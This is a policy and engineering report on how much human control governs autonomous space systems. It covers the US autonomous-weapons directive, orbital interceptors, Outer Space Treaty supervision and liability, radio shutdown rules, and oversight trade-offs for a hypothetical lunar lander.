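The United States publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, so anyone can check which space functions it covers. Militaries reveal far less about how, in practice, they divide work between people and software when warning of missiles, jamming signals or inspecting other countries' satellites.

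### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

It distinguishes weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find them, rank them and time the shot. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A weapon with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who watches and can override it, still counts as autonomous.

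An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. They check, for example, that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons for the local defence of staffed installations or crewed craft against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only objects
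- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, if they engage only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (force without physical impact, such as jamming) against objects

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The 2023 directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on September 3, but on September 16 Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the department's rule. Congress may also add limits. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), a bill introduced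 in June, proposes design and safety requirements for these weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a committee approved rules in July, though committee approval doesn't make them law.

Critics have long found the directive too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons, and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the review process without adding major limits. Officials also don't always follow the department's other guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with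 the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use.

### Functions in order of consequence

The directive mentions space only when it defines a remotely operated platform, but it applies to weapons anywhere. Its exclusions matter more for satellites, because it doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons.

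| Function | What software can do | Does the directive apply? | Human judgement it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and missile warning | Detect launches, track missiles, send alerts | Not to an unarmed satellite that isn't part of a weapon system | None |
| Evading a threat | Plan and fly the manoeuvre | Not to an unarmed satellite | None |
| Approaching and inspecting | Fly the approach, take pictures | Not to an unarmed inspector | None |
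| Jamming | Find a signal, tune to it, transmit | Yes, if the jammer is a weapon system | "Appropriate" judgement, but no senior review if it only affects objects |
| Destroying a target | Identify, track and hit it | Yes | "Appropriate" judgement, plus senior review if software selects the target and no exemption fits |

Software can raise a missile alarm without human approval, but people need to judge whether the alarm is real before anyone retaliates. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds. A false alarm does less harm if it only sends people to shelter. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) cites the example of Israel's Home Front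 Command, which can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection with no human in the chain. The command wrote the rules beforehand and has tested them against thousands of real launches.

The directive's exclusion becomes harder to apply when a warning satellite's data go straight to an interceptor. Software that picks out targets may then form part of a weapon system, even if it runs on an unarmed spacecraft. CSIS wants the rules to treat this whole chain of software as a weapon system in its own right.

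Evasion harms nobody directly, so it is a good function to delegate to the satellite. But it uses propellant and may interrupt the satellite's work. An opponent who discovers that a satellite dodges anything within 50 kilometres could approach it repeatedly until its tanks are empty. Operators could limit how much propellant the satellite may use before it needs human approval.

Jamming gets a lighter review because it usually ends when the transmitter is turned off. The effects can still be serious if the satellite also carries emergency calls, and software that measures only radio signals won't detect that. Destroying a satellite is irreversible and can leave debris that threatens other spacecraft for years. The directive doesn't mention orbital debris, so planners have to consider it under the broader requirement to avoid unacceptable collateral damage.

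### Is there time to approve a response?

*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, published in The Space Review in 2026, argued that human approval can become physically impossible in geostationary orbit. In its example, an early warning satellite detects a hostile craft closing in and has seconds to evade it or use defensive countermeasures. The essay attributes this to a "massive light-time delay" and the time people need to see the threat, analyse it, get approval and send a command.

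Signal delay can't support this argument, because a round trip to geostationary orbit takes about 0.24 seconds, a tiny fraction of the time available in any of these invented cases.

| Distance when detected | Closing speed | Time until contact | Share taken by the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 10 m/s | 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.002% |
| 100 km | 100 m/s | 17 minutes | 0.02% |
| 10 km | 100 m/s | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.2% |
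| 10 km | 1,000 m/s | 10 seconds | 2.4% |

A person can't assess an attack and approve a response in ten seconds, even with an instant link. The argument for autonomous response therefore has to rest on late detection, a slow chain of approval or a broken link, rather than on signal delay.

Better sensors can give people more time by spotting the threat sooner. Commanders can speed up approval by giving a duty officer authority in advance. Neither helps if an enemy jams the link. The essay's argument is stronger here, because a satellite that can't receive commands must either act alone or do nothing. The essay describes jamming as a daily or near-daily threat.

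Even a satellite that reacts autonomously may not escape an attack. If its thrusters add one centimetre a second to its speed every second, it moves only half a metre in ten seconds, 50 metres in 100 seconds, and about five kilometres in 1,000 seconds. Dodging therefore works best when it starts early, which is also when people are most likely to have time to decide. If only seconds are left, a countermeasure against the attacker may be the only useful response, so the essay's case for delegation is most urgent for countermeasures, the riskier of its two options.

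The Space Review proposes that the US Space Force state in its doctrine when a spacecraft may make decisions autonomously and who is accountable for its errors. It also proposes that designers build limits into the hardware and software from the start, and that each craft record its autonomous decisions in a tamper-proof log for commanders to audit when contact resumes.

The first two would settle most questions of authority before a crisis, but a fixed threshold is risky if an enemy learns it, so operators need a secure way to change it. The audit helps correct rules and assign responsibility, but it comes too late to prevent a war. The log may also be lost with the satellite. It needs to include the original sensor readings, because a craft's estimate of its own situation can be wrong, as DART's was when it hit its target.

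### One approach, several meanings

A spacecraft that slowly approaches another one may be about to photograph it, refuel it or disable it, and the approach can look identical in all three cases until the last few metres. Mission Extension Vehicle-2's docking in 2021 was a service because the other satellite's owner had paid for it, but the same movements towards a rival's satellite could be an attack.

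The function therefore depends on facts that a camera can't see, such as the owner's consent, the equipment on board and the controllers' orders. Software can check a list of agreed visits, but an unlisted visitor isn't necessarily hostile. The directive may exclude a robotic arm used for repairs but cover the same arm if the military intends it to break antennas.

Gopalaswamy and Dant cite two air defence cases in which detection succeeded but identification failed. In December 2023, drones flew over an American base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but couldn't establish their intent, and nobody had authority to act. The following month, an attack drone reached an outpost in Jordan as a friendly drone was returning. The outpost fired no interceptor, and three soldiers died. More automation could have sped up the response in Jordan, but the software would also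 have needed to distinguish the attack drone from the friendly one.

In orbit, two automatic responses could also trigger each other. Suppose one country sends a craft to inspect another's missile warning satellite. When the craft comes within 50 kilometres, the satellite automatically jams the craft's link. The craft's software treats this as an attack and jams the satellite in return. The satellite's owner stops receiving missile warnings and has to consider whether a missile attack is about to follow. Both systems worked as programmed, and nobody chose to escalate. If the craft had been programmed to retreat when it lost its link, the exchange would have ended after the first jamming.

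Unsettled law could add to the confusion. Massingham and Stephens, in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*, write that an autonomous craft's actions could in theory count as a use of force and draw a state into an armed conflict. A state might argue that a malfunction was a mistake, but that argument is weaker if it never built in a fail-safe. They found no state practice on whether an autonomous act in space would be attributable to a state. They suggest that militaries discuss how to interpret each other's intentions and agree on safe zones for autonomous systems. A safe zone would give software a simple boundary to follow, although crossing it wouldn't prove hostile intent.

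### The planned Golden Dome interceptors

Golden Dome is a planned American missile defence that would include interceptors in low Earth orbit. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that all the competing companies had passed the first of four development stages by August 2026. The Space Force aims to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028. The final test, destroying a missile in flight, is planned for 2029, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*. The Pentagon hasn't decided whether to produce the interceptors.

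On September 14, the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, said its command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation." The same day, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States already has space control weapons in orbit.

Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, object that Guetlein's description doesn't specify who decides that the threat has accelerated or which engagements the system may then begin on its own. An adversary might also learn what triggers the change. They searched the contracts awarded so far and found none for the rule that connects sensors to interceptors, or for testing it.

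The change Guetlein describes would also cross the directive's main dividing line, between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The interceptor is semi-autonomous if operators select each missile or a particular salvo as the target, and autonomous if software selects the targets. The directive requires senior review for a system with both modes, even if it nearly always operates in the semi-autonomous one.

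On a plain reading, an autonomous interceptor for defending a whole country needs the senior review. Golden Dome might claim the exemption for defending staffed installations, which allows the weapon to be located away from the installation. But that exemption covers "local defense", and an interceptor that hits a missile soon after launch may do so before anyone knows where the missile is going. The exemption also requires operators to be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

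### Who controls what, when and how

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines who should control what, when and how, in more detail than terms such as "human in the loop" allow. It groups the methods of control into limits on the weapon's use, control of its surroundings, and supervision by people who can intervene.

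A hypothetical missile's engines burn for 180 seconds. Satellites need 45 seconds to confirm the launch and work out the missile's track, and an interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it. That leaves 35 seconds to decide whether to intercept the missile before the engines stop. An operator might be able to assess one missile in that time, but with 20 missiles they would have less than two seconds for each. They could instead approve intercepting the salvo as a group, which the directive allows.

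| Who | When | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and senior officials | Before the interceptor enters service | The kinds of target it accepts and whether it can break off an attack |
| Commander | Before activation | The region, the hours and the number of interceptors it may use |
| Operator | During the 35 seconds | Whether the salvo is an attack and which tracks to engage |
| Operator with a working link | During the interceptor's flight | Whether to call off the attack |
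| Investigators | Afterwards | Whether to change the rules or withdraw the weapon |

In missile defense, human control comes mostly from limits on use. For example, the commander can exclude the flight paths of announced space launches, which could carry astronauts. The defender has little control over the surroundings, because it doesn't choose where the missiles take off or what else is in the sky.

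If software also takes over the operator's decision, the last person to exercise judgement before an attack is the commander who activates the system, without knowing which missile it will hit, when or where. Boulanin and colleagues consider this the core problem with autonomous weapons. They conclude that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects and be able to limit them as humanitarian law requires. Tight limits on region and time make this easier, while a standing order to hit any rising missile makes it much harder.

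### Human judgement and military speed

Humanitarian law requires the people who plan an attack to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to avoid excessive civilian harm. These judgments often depend on context. A satellite may carry both military messages and a hospital's telephone calls, and recognising the satellite is not enough to weigh one against the other. If software decides whether to attack, it may also be hard to establish who was responsible for a mistake.

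Advocates of delegation can reply that this difficulty is smaller for an interceptor aimed at a missile, because the missile may be about to kill thousands of people and waiting for approval could allow that to happen. This argument is strong if the target really is an attacking missile, but the software could mistake a civilian rocket for one. Errors are also more likely in a large attack, when there are many decoys, a lot of debris and the least time for people to check.

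Having a human in the loop does not guarantee good judgement either. Anna Mysyshyn, an AI governance researcher quoted by Defense News, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". If a person had two seconds for each missile, approval would be even more of a formality than a two-minute check of a Starlink manoeuvre. At the same hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said policymakers should consider how a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions, as well as how autonomous it is.

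The military argument that autonomy is needed for speed also applies mainly to defence. A country that plans to jam or destroy another's satellite usually chooses when to start. It can spend hours or days considering who uses the satellite, where the debris will go and how the owner will respond, so a shortage of time is rarely a good reason to leave that decision to software.

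## What space law requires of human supervision

Space law makes governments responsible for supervising the companies that fly spacecraft, but the main treaties don't require that a person be able to command the craft. The radio regulations contain the most direct international requirement for a command link, but it covers only switching off the transmitter. A private spacecraft planned for 2027, AstroForge's Autonomy-1, may test how much an operator can do without sending commands.

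### Supervising the operator or the spacecraft

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the basis of space law, makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the "appropriate" state. The treaty does not define any of these phrases.

The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies. The result is unusual. As the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) explains, a state normally doesn't answer for private actors unless they act under its authority or control, or it had a duty to prevent what they did. (A working group wrote the study, which isn't a formal position of the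 Institute.)

"Continuing supervision" can mean that the state supervises the operator, without controlling the spacecraft itself. The state licenses the mission, requires reports and can withdraw the licence or impose penalties. The UN General Assembly took this view in 2013, when it recommended that states supervise private missions through measures such as inspections and reporting requirements.

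The phrase can also mean that someone must be able to intervene in the flight. The best argument for this reading is the word "continuing", because withdrawing a licence after launch changes nothing on a craft that can't receive commands. France's 2011 technical regulation similarly required operators to be able to receive information about a spacecraft's condition and send it commands throughout the operation. This is one way a state can choose to carry out its duty, but it doesn't show that the treaty obliges other states to do the same.

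The regulatory reading fits the text and most states' practice better. The treaty's drafters also knew of satellites that nobody could command, such as Sputnik 1, which had no command receiver. But a government flew Sputnik, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters expected from private operators.

### "Jurisdiction and control"

Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object retains "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. States act as if they keep this control even after a satellite stops working, which suggests that "control" does not mean the technical ability to steer. Cosmos 2251, for example, was still Russia's satellite when it hit Iridium 33 in 2009, although it had been defunct for years.

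The more natural reading of "control" is therefore a legal right to decide what happens to the object. The objection is that the word then adds little to "jurisdiction", and lawyers try to give each word in a treaty some effect. One answer is that jurisdiction is the power to apply laws to the object, while control is the right to direct its operation, which a state can hold without having the means to use it.

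### Companies without a national law

American lawyers disagree about whether Article VI binds a company if Congress hasn't passed a law to apply it. The FAA licenses launches and re-entries, the FCC licenses radio transmissions, and another agency licenses private Earth imaging, but no agency has had clear authority over some newer activities, such as asteroid mining.

Laura Montgomery, a former FAA lawyer, told Congress in 2017 that Article VI isn't "self-executing", meaning that it doesn't bind companies until Congress makes it domestic law. She also argued that the treaty lets each country choose which activities need authorisation. On her view, an agency can't block a mission just because nobody has been assigned to supervise it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which wasn't about space, supports the general principle that courts don't enforce such treaties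 without legislation.

The White House science office took a different position in 2016, when it told Congress that the country needed a new authorisation process to meet its treaty obligations for such missions. An executive order of August 2025 told the Commerce Department to propose one for activities that existing rules don't clearly cover.

Even if Montgomery is right, the United States remains responsible to other countries and could have to answer for a private mission that no American agency had the power to stop. The company would have no duty to ensure that people could intervene unless one of its licences required it.

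### Which state has to supervise

Another difficulty is identifying the "appropriate" state. The International Institute of Space Law gives the example of a communications satellite that relies on cloud computing. An operator in State A runs the satellite, a company in State B developed and maintains its AI, and the server and data centre are in States C and D. Most legal scholars hold that the "appropriate" state is at least the one with jurisdiction over the satellite.

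The working group couldn't agree on how far this extends. One member argued that State B could be responsible, since it may be the only state able to supervise the software's maintenance and updates. Others favoured the state that deploys, controls and operates the satellite. Both positions link supervision to practical influence over the machine, which brings them closer to the command reading, but neither requires a person to be able to intervene in flight.

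In practice, supervision may need both states. State A can order the operator to stop using the software, but it may be unable to make a foreign developer hand over its test records or correct a fault.

### Liability on Earth and in orbit

The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the "launching state" liable for damage. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. An object can have several launching states, and a victim can claim from any of them.

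| Where the damage occurs | Standard | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| On the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight | Absolute liability | Damage, its cause and a launching state |
| Elsewhere, to another state's space object or to people or property on board | Liability for fault | The same, and fault |

An astronaut on a spacewalk is not "on board", so the International Institute of Space Law suggests that a claim for their injuries would have to rely on the broader wording of the Outer Space Treaty. This could matter if an autonomous servicing craft struck someone working outside a station.

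Liability for damage on the ground doesn't depend on whether a person or a computer was controlling the spacecraft. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. Under the Liability Convention, Canada didn't have to prove that anyone had made a mistake, and the same would have been true if an AI had been flying the satellite.

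The fault rule for damage in space is largely untested. No state made a formal claim under the Liability Convention after the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251.

### A collision caused by a learned controller

Suppose a neural network plans small orbit corrections for a satellite launched by State A. (The network AFRL flew controlled only a satellite's orientation, not its orbit.) State B's satellite can't manoeuvre. The two should pass 800 metres apart, with an uncertainty of 200 metres and a combined radius of 10 metres, which makes the collision probability about 1 in 2.4 million. Then radiation corrupts a sensor reading, the network responds with an unnecessary burn, and the satellites collide.

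State B can use tracking data to show that the other satellite left its predicted path, but proving fault is harder. The convention doesn't define fault, and it makes a state liable only for its own fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible". A neural network isn't legally a person, so State B has to find a human mistake that led to the burn.

| Possible mistake | Evidence needed | Difficulty |
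|---|---|---|
| Training left out corrupted readings | Training data and simulator settings | The developer may be in a third country |
| Engineers tested too little | Test records | The treaties set no minimum |
| No independent monitor could block a dangerous burn | Design documents | The treaties don't require a monitor |
| Staff ignored signs of trouble | Telemetry and control-room logs | The signs may have reached the ground too late |
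| The regulator approved a poor design | The licence file | Parts of it may be confidential |

The convention doesn't say what level of risk separates careful use from reckless use, and the same test record might look careful for one satellite but reckless for a fleet. If the network passed 10,000 independent and realistic simulated encounters without an error, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a satellite with 50 encounters in its lifetime would have a 1.5% chance of failure, and a fleet of 1,000 such satellites would have about 15 failures on average.

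Investigators can sometimes trace a failure in ordinary software to one decision, as they did with DART's lowered gain setting. A neural network has no equivalent line of code. If the sensor readings survive, engineers can run them through a copy of the network and reproduce the burn command. This shows what the network did, but not whether anyone was careless in building it.

State A might also blame a foreign developer and argue that it isn't responsible for that company. The International Institute of Space Law says lawyers disagree about whether AI needs new rules. Some would treat its failures like any other software glitch and apply existing product liability law, whether the cause was bad programming, poor training data or radiation. Others think this law doesn't suit systems that adapt and act unpredictably. Product liability can help an operator recover money from a developer, but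 it doesn't settle whether State A was at fault towards State B.

Human approval could make the claim easier to prove, because State B could ask what the person knew and whether approving the burn was reasonable. This gives operators a perverse incentive to remove people from decisions. The incentive weakens if courts or claims commissions treat removing people as a possible fault in itself. For example, a claimant could probably prove from the design that an operator chose before launch to leave out a command receiver.

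### The radio off switch

The Radio Regulations are a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequency use. Rule 22.1 requires space stations, a term that here includes any satellite with a transmitter, to carry devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever the regulations require it. This is meant to stop satellites from interfering with one another. American rules vary by type of licence.

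| Rule | What it covers | Accepted ways to stop transmissions |
|---|---|---|
| ITU rule 22.1 | Space stations generally | Telecommand |
| FCC section 25.207 | Commercial satellites | Ground command, a timer, battery life or a similar device |
| FCC streamlined process | Small satellites that qualify for it | Command from the ground |
| FCC amateur rules | Amateur satellites | Telecommand |

A satellite with only a timer could meet the FCC's long-standing commercial rule but not the ITU rules, which call for a telecommand. The United States has accepted the ITU rules, so a licence for such a satellite could conflict with the government's obligations.

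Rule 22.1 requires less human control than it might seem to. A simple receiver connected only to the transmitter's power switch would satisfy it, even if nobody could steer the craft or stop a manoeuvre. Ground software could send the command instead of a person. Switching off the transmitter also ends telemetry, so people could no longer monitor an autonomous craft that was still acting.

A switch may also fail. The communications satellite Galaxy 15 had the required link, but in April 2010 it stopped responding to commands and kept transmitting as it drifted past other satellites. The operators of those satellites had to work around it until December, when Galaxy 15's battery ran down, its computer reset and controllers regained command.

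### AstroForge's Autonomy-1

AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to fly Autonomy-1, a spacecraft that would complete its mission after separating from the rocket "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The chief executive, Matt Gialich, says that data will flow in only one direction. The craft is due to fly in Earth orbit in early 2027 with a NASA payload, and the plan includes a period in shadow mode. If the shadow-mode period is part of this flight, a preset rule will have to end it, because no person will send the order.

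Autonomy-1 would not be the first spacecraft to fly without commands, despite the company's claim. Sputnik 1 did so, and DART couldn't receive any in 2005. Unlike those two, Autonomy-1 would be private, so the duty of continuing supervision would apply.

Autonomy-1's compliance with ITU rule 22.1 depends largely on whether AstroForge leaves out the command receiver or simply doesn't plan to use one. With a receiver that can switch off the transmitter, the craft could comply and still finish its mission without a command. Without a receiver, sending data one way would conflict with the ITU rule, even if a timer satisfied the FCC. Operating autonomously doesn't exempt the craft, because it will need a radio licence to send its data home. AstroForge announced in October 2024 that the FCC had approved a licence for an earlier deep-space mission.

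Under the regulatory reading, Article VI is unlikely to stop the flight if American agencies authorise it and AstroForge reports to them. Under the command reading, the agencies would have to ask what they could do if something went wrong with the craft. Because Autonomy-1 would send data but not receive it, it also couldn't get the collision warnings that even Starlink satellites depend on. It would have to rely on its own sensors, an orbit with little traffic, or other operators moving out of its way. If it hit a satellite whose operator had warned AstroForge in time, the decision to do without commands would be strong evidence of fault.

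The schedule is uncertain. Wall links the flight with Nova, a new rocket from Stoke Space. According to *Stoke Space завершила разработку двигателя для новой многоразовой ракеты Nova* (2026), the company has finished developing the first-stage engine but is still testing the upper stage, and expects Nova's first launch in 2027.

### Proposals for AI in space

The International Institute of Space Law borrows the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons. It notes that one state might take this to require a human in the loop, while another might accept responsible programming alone. The institute's working group thinks that continuous human involvement suits many uses, but that signal delay makes it difficult in deep space. It therefore recommends matching the degree of control to each operation's risks and building much of that control into the system during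 development.

This approach agrees with engineering practice, but the group's scale measures risk rather than function. It names a few tasks that need transparent reporting and human oversight, such as collision prediction and autonomous manoeuvres, but doesn't specify whether a person should approve each manoeuvre, watch with the power to veto or review the records afterwards. Whether the rule is workable for a fleet like Starlink depends on which of these it requires.

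Its other proposals would make mistakes easier to trace and pay for. Operators would keep decision logs and clear chains of command, carry compulsory insurance, and face strict liability. An international fund would cover larger losses. Under strict liability, State B would not have to look for a human mistake in the neural network. The group also wants the UN's space committee to set up a working group on AI, and suggests reviewing the rules every 12 to 24 months because the technology changes quickly.

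The European Commission's proposed EU Space Act of June 2025 comes closer to dividing duties by function, with separate provisions for matters such as launch safety, collision avoidance and in-orbit servicing. They mostly concern results, such as avoiding collisions and limiting debris, rather than whether a person or a computer achieves them.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the AI systems it classes as high-risk and, where appropriate, intervene or stop them. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Spacecraft aren't a separate category on the Act's high-risk list, so a satellite would have to qualify in another way, for example because its AI is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. A communications satellite might meet that test, but a space telescope probably wouldn't.

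## Why the right degree is hard to set for a particular mission

Laws such as the EU's AI Act leave engineers to work out how much human oversight a particular spacecraft needs, and two competent teams can reach different answers for the same craft.

Suppose a company flies a reusable lander that carries cargo from lunar orbit to the Moon's south polar region. On its first trip, it works alone. On its second, it lands near another company's drilling rig and powers it. On its third, it brings supplies to astronauts living in a nearby habitat.

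### One lander at three stages

The lander's software steers it to a touchdown point, distributes its electricity and responds to faults. The table gives one reasonable way to oversee these functions on each trip. The rules in each column also apply in the next unless that column replaces them.

| Function | Alone | Beside the rig | Near astronauts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | People approve the start of the descent, and the software picks any safe spot within a kilometre | The two companies agree a smaller landing zone beforehand | The descent starts only after the astronauts confirm that they are under cover |
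| Power | The software switches equipment on and off within preset limits | It warns the rig's owner before cutting the rig's supply, unless the lander is about to fail | It may switch a cable off, but only an astronaut at the site may switch one on |
| Fault recovery | The lander enters safe mode and waits for Earth | Safe mode keeps the rig's heaters running | Safe mode also holds any load on the crane until the astronauts have moved away |

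The software does nearly the same job on all three trips, but its mistakes have different consequences. Wrongly switching on a power cable wastes a little energy on the first trip, but on the third it could electrocute an astronaut who is plugging the cable in. Safe mode protects the lander on every trip, but an ordinary safe mode would also cut off the rig and let its drill freeze in the hole.

Landing close to other equipment is a known hazard. In 1969 Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, an old uncrewed probe, and its exhaust sandblasted the probe with lunar dust. In *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*, Dickinson, Grouchy and colleagues (2025) expect the risks from lunar robots to grow, from a robot working alone that can lose its owner money to later ones that could damage other people's hardware or injure astronauts.

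### Where two teams disagree

On the second trip, the software may detect boulders at the planned landing point. One team would let it land only in a narrow zone far from the rig and return to orbit if no spot there was safe. Another would let it use a wider zone that extends closer to the rig.

Suppose the software finds no safe spot in the narrow zone on 3% of landing attempts, and the lander has to return to orbit, which fails one time in ten. The chance of losing the lander and its cargo, together worth $200 million, is then 0.3%. In the wide zone the chance is 0.1%, but the exhaust damages the rig on 2% of landings.

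| Average cost per landing | Narrow zone | Wide zone |
|---|---|---|
| To the lander's owner | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| To the rig's owner, if damage costs $50 million | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| To the rig's owner, if damage costs $10 million | $0 | $200,000 |

The narrow zone is cheaper for the two companies together only if damage to the rig costs more than $20 million, but the wide zone is cheaper for the lander's owner either way. Two teams could therefore use the same method and still disagree about which zone to choose, because nobody has measured how much damage the dust would do and because they may count a neighbour's losses differently. A questionnaire such as NASA's FLOAAT would not resolve this, because its scores depend on who fills it in and the two teams would answer differently.

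On the third trip both teams would choose the narrow zone, but they might disagree about whether to give the astronauts an abort button. Astronauts at the site can see the lander and reach it by radio almost instantly, which controllers on Earth can't. But if they press the button when the lander is 20 metres up, the engine has to throttle up and will throw more stones at them. The teams could agree to make the button work only above 100 metres, but that is where the astronauts are least able to see what is going wrong.

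### Functions that depend on one another

The lander loses contact with Earth for six hours whenever its relay satellite is out of view. Suppose the team lets the software unload cargo during these gaps but requires human approval for every repair. An hour into a gap, a battery heater fails. The software isn't allowed to switch to the spare heater, so the lander stops work and waits five hours for contact. If the battery freezes after three hours, the company loses the lander.

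The team has delegated the plan, but the plan only works if the team also delegates some fault recovery. That recovery may need authority over power, because the spare heater might take electricity from the crane or the rig. If the team scores each function separately, it can end up with three levels that are each sensible alone but don't work together.

A NASA team reached a similar conclusion after examining twelve subsystems of a crewed spacecraft in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018). The team's most important design requirement was to establish early how the subsystems depend on one another. The team also noted that designers can lengthen the time before a fault becomes critical.

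The lander's engineers could also use a larger, better insulated battery, which might stay warm for eight hours and let people on Earth keep the decision about the heater. One team might accept the extra weight, while another might delegate the repair to software and carry more cargo. The degree of oversight therefore depends partly on the hardware, which engineers have to choose before they know how well the software performs.

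### Crewed vehicles with nobody aboard

Badger notes that spacecraft and habitats for crewed Mars missions will be empty most of the time. The study considers a ship that waits in orbit around Mars while its crew explores the surface for about 500 days. NASA calls such a ship "dormant", but most of its systems keep running. With no crew aboard, many faults become less serious because they can't hurt anyone, but they also become harder to fix. On the International Space Station, the crew often takes samples, looks for leaks and makes repairs by hand, while people on the ground analyse nearly all the data.

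The study therefore requires the empty ship to operate without the ground for two to three weeks. Each subsystem must also work for more than an hour without sending telemetry, and a fault must take at least several hours to become critical, so that the crew on the surface has time to respond.

The lunar habitat has the same problem when its astronauts go home and the lander keeps it powered until the next crew arrives. NASA's human-rating rules let a crew override much of the automation, but nobody is there to do so between crews. The team can't simply return to the settings from the first trip, because a mistake could still ruin the air or water the next astronauts will need.

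Just before the astronauts arrive, the software must bring the empty habitat back into full operation. One team might have controllers on Earth approve each system as it starts. Another might let the software start everything and have the astronauts enter in spacesuits, ready to make repairs. The second plan needs less work from the controllers but exposes the crew to more risk.

### Software updates

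After the second trip, engineers retrain the boulder-detection program because it mistook some shadows for craters. The new version handles shadows better but may make other mistakes that the people who approved the old version never saw.

Dickinson and colleagues would repeat at least some tests after any change to the software or its surroundings. Even a small second rover in the work area would count as a change if nobody coordinated the two vehicles. The researchers allow "credit" for earlier tests but don't specify how much. One team might therefore repeat only the landing tests, while another might also repeat the power tests because the new program needs more computing and draws more electricity.

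Having people recheck everything an automated system does can remove much of the reason for automating. The Automated Robotics Mission Designer runs on the ground and plans the movements of the space station's robotic arms. It paid for itself within 18 months, and NASA has reduced its checks as confidence has grown, although the few remaining errors are often so subtle that only an expert would notice them. The Mobile Servicing System Application Computer, also used for the arms, runs on the station, so NASA treats it and every script it produces as flight software. Certified controllers have to test each script in a simulator, which makes the system safer but uses up some of the labour the system was meant to save.

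### Too few landings to learn from

Even if the software never changed, the team would need a very long record to show that serious failures were rare. The table gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a run of independent trials that all succeeded.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

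Dickinson and colleagues give a 99.7% success rate as an example of a certification threshold. To demonstrate that rate with real landings, the team would need about 1,000 landings without a failure, which would take 250 years at four a year. By comparison, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel by January 2025. Simulations can add thousands of lunar landings, but they include only the dust, shadows and sensor faults that their designers anticipated.

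Dickinson and colleagues set a minimum of ten trials per task for their planned demonstration of a robotic arm on a stationary lander. That is reasonable for an arm that can't reach anyone else's equipment and will work autonomously only after the main mission. They calculate that ten trials would establish the average positioning error to within 0.7%, but this figure fits a 1% spread between trials rather than the 0.1% error they assume. Even a precise average would be little help in predicting how often the arm will fail badly.

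### Supervisors who approve without checking

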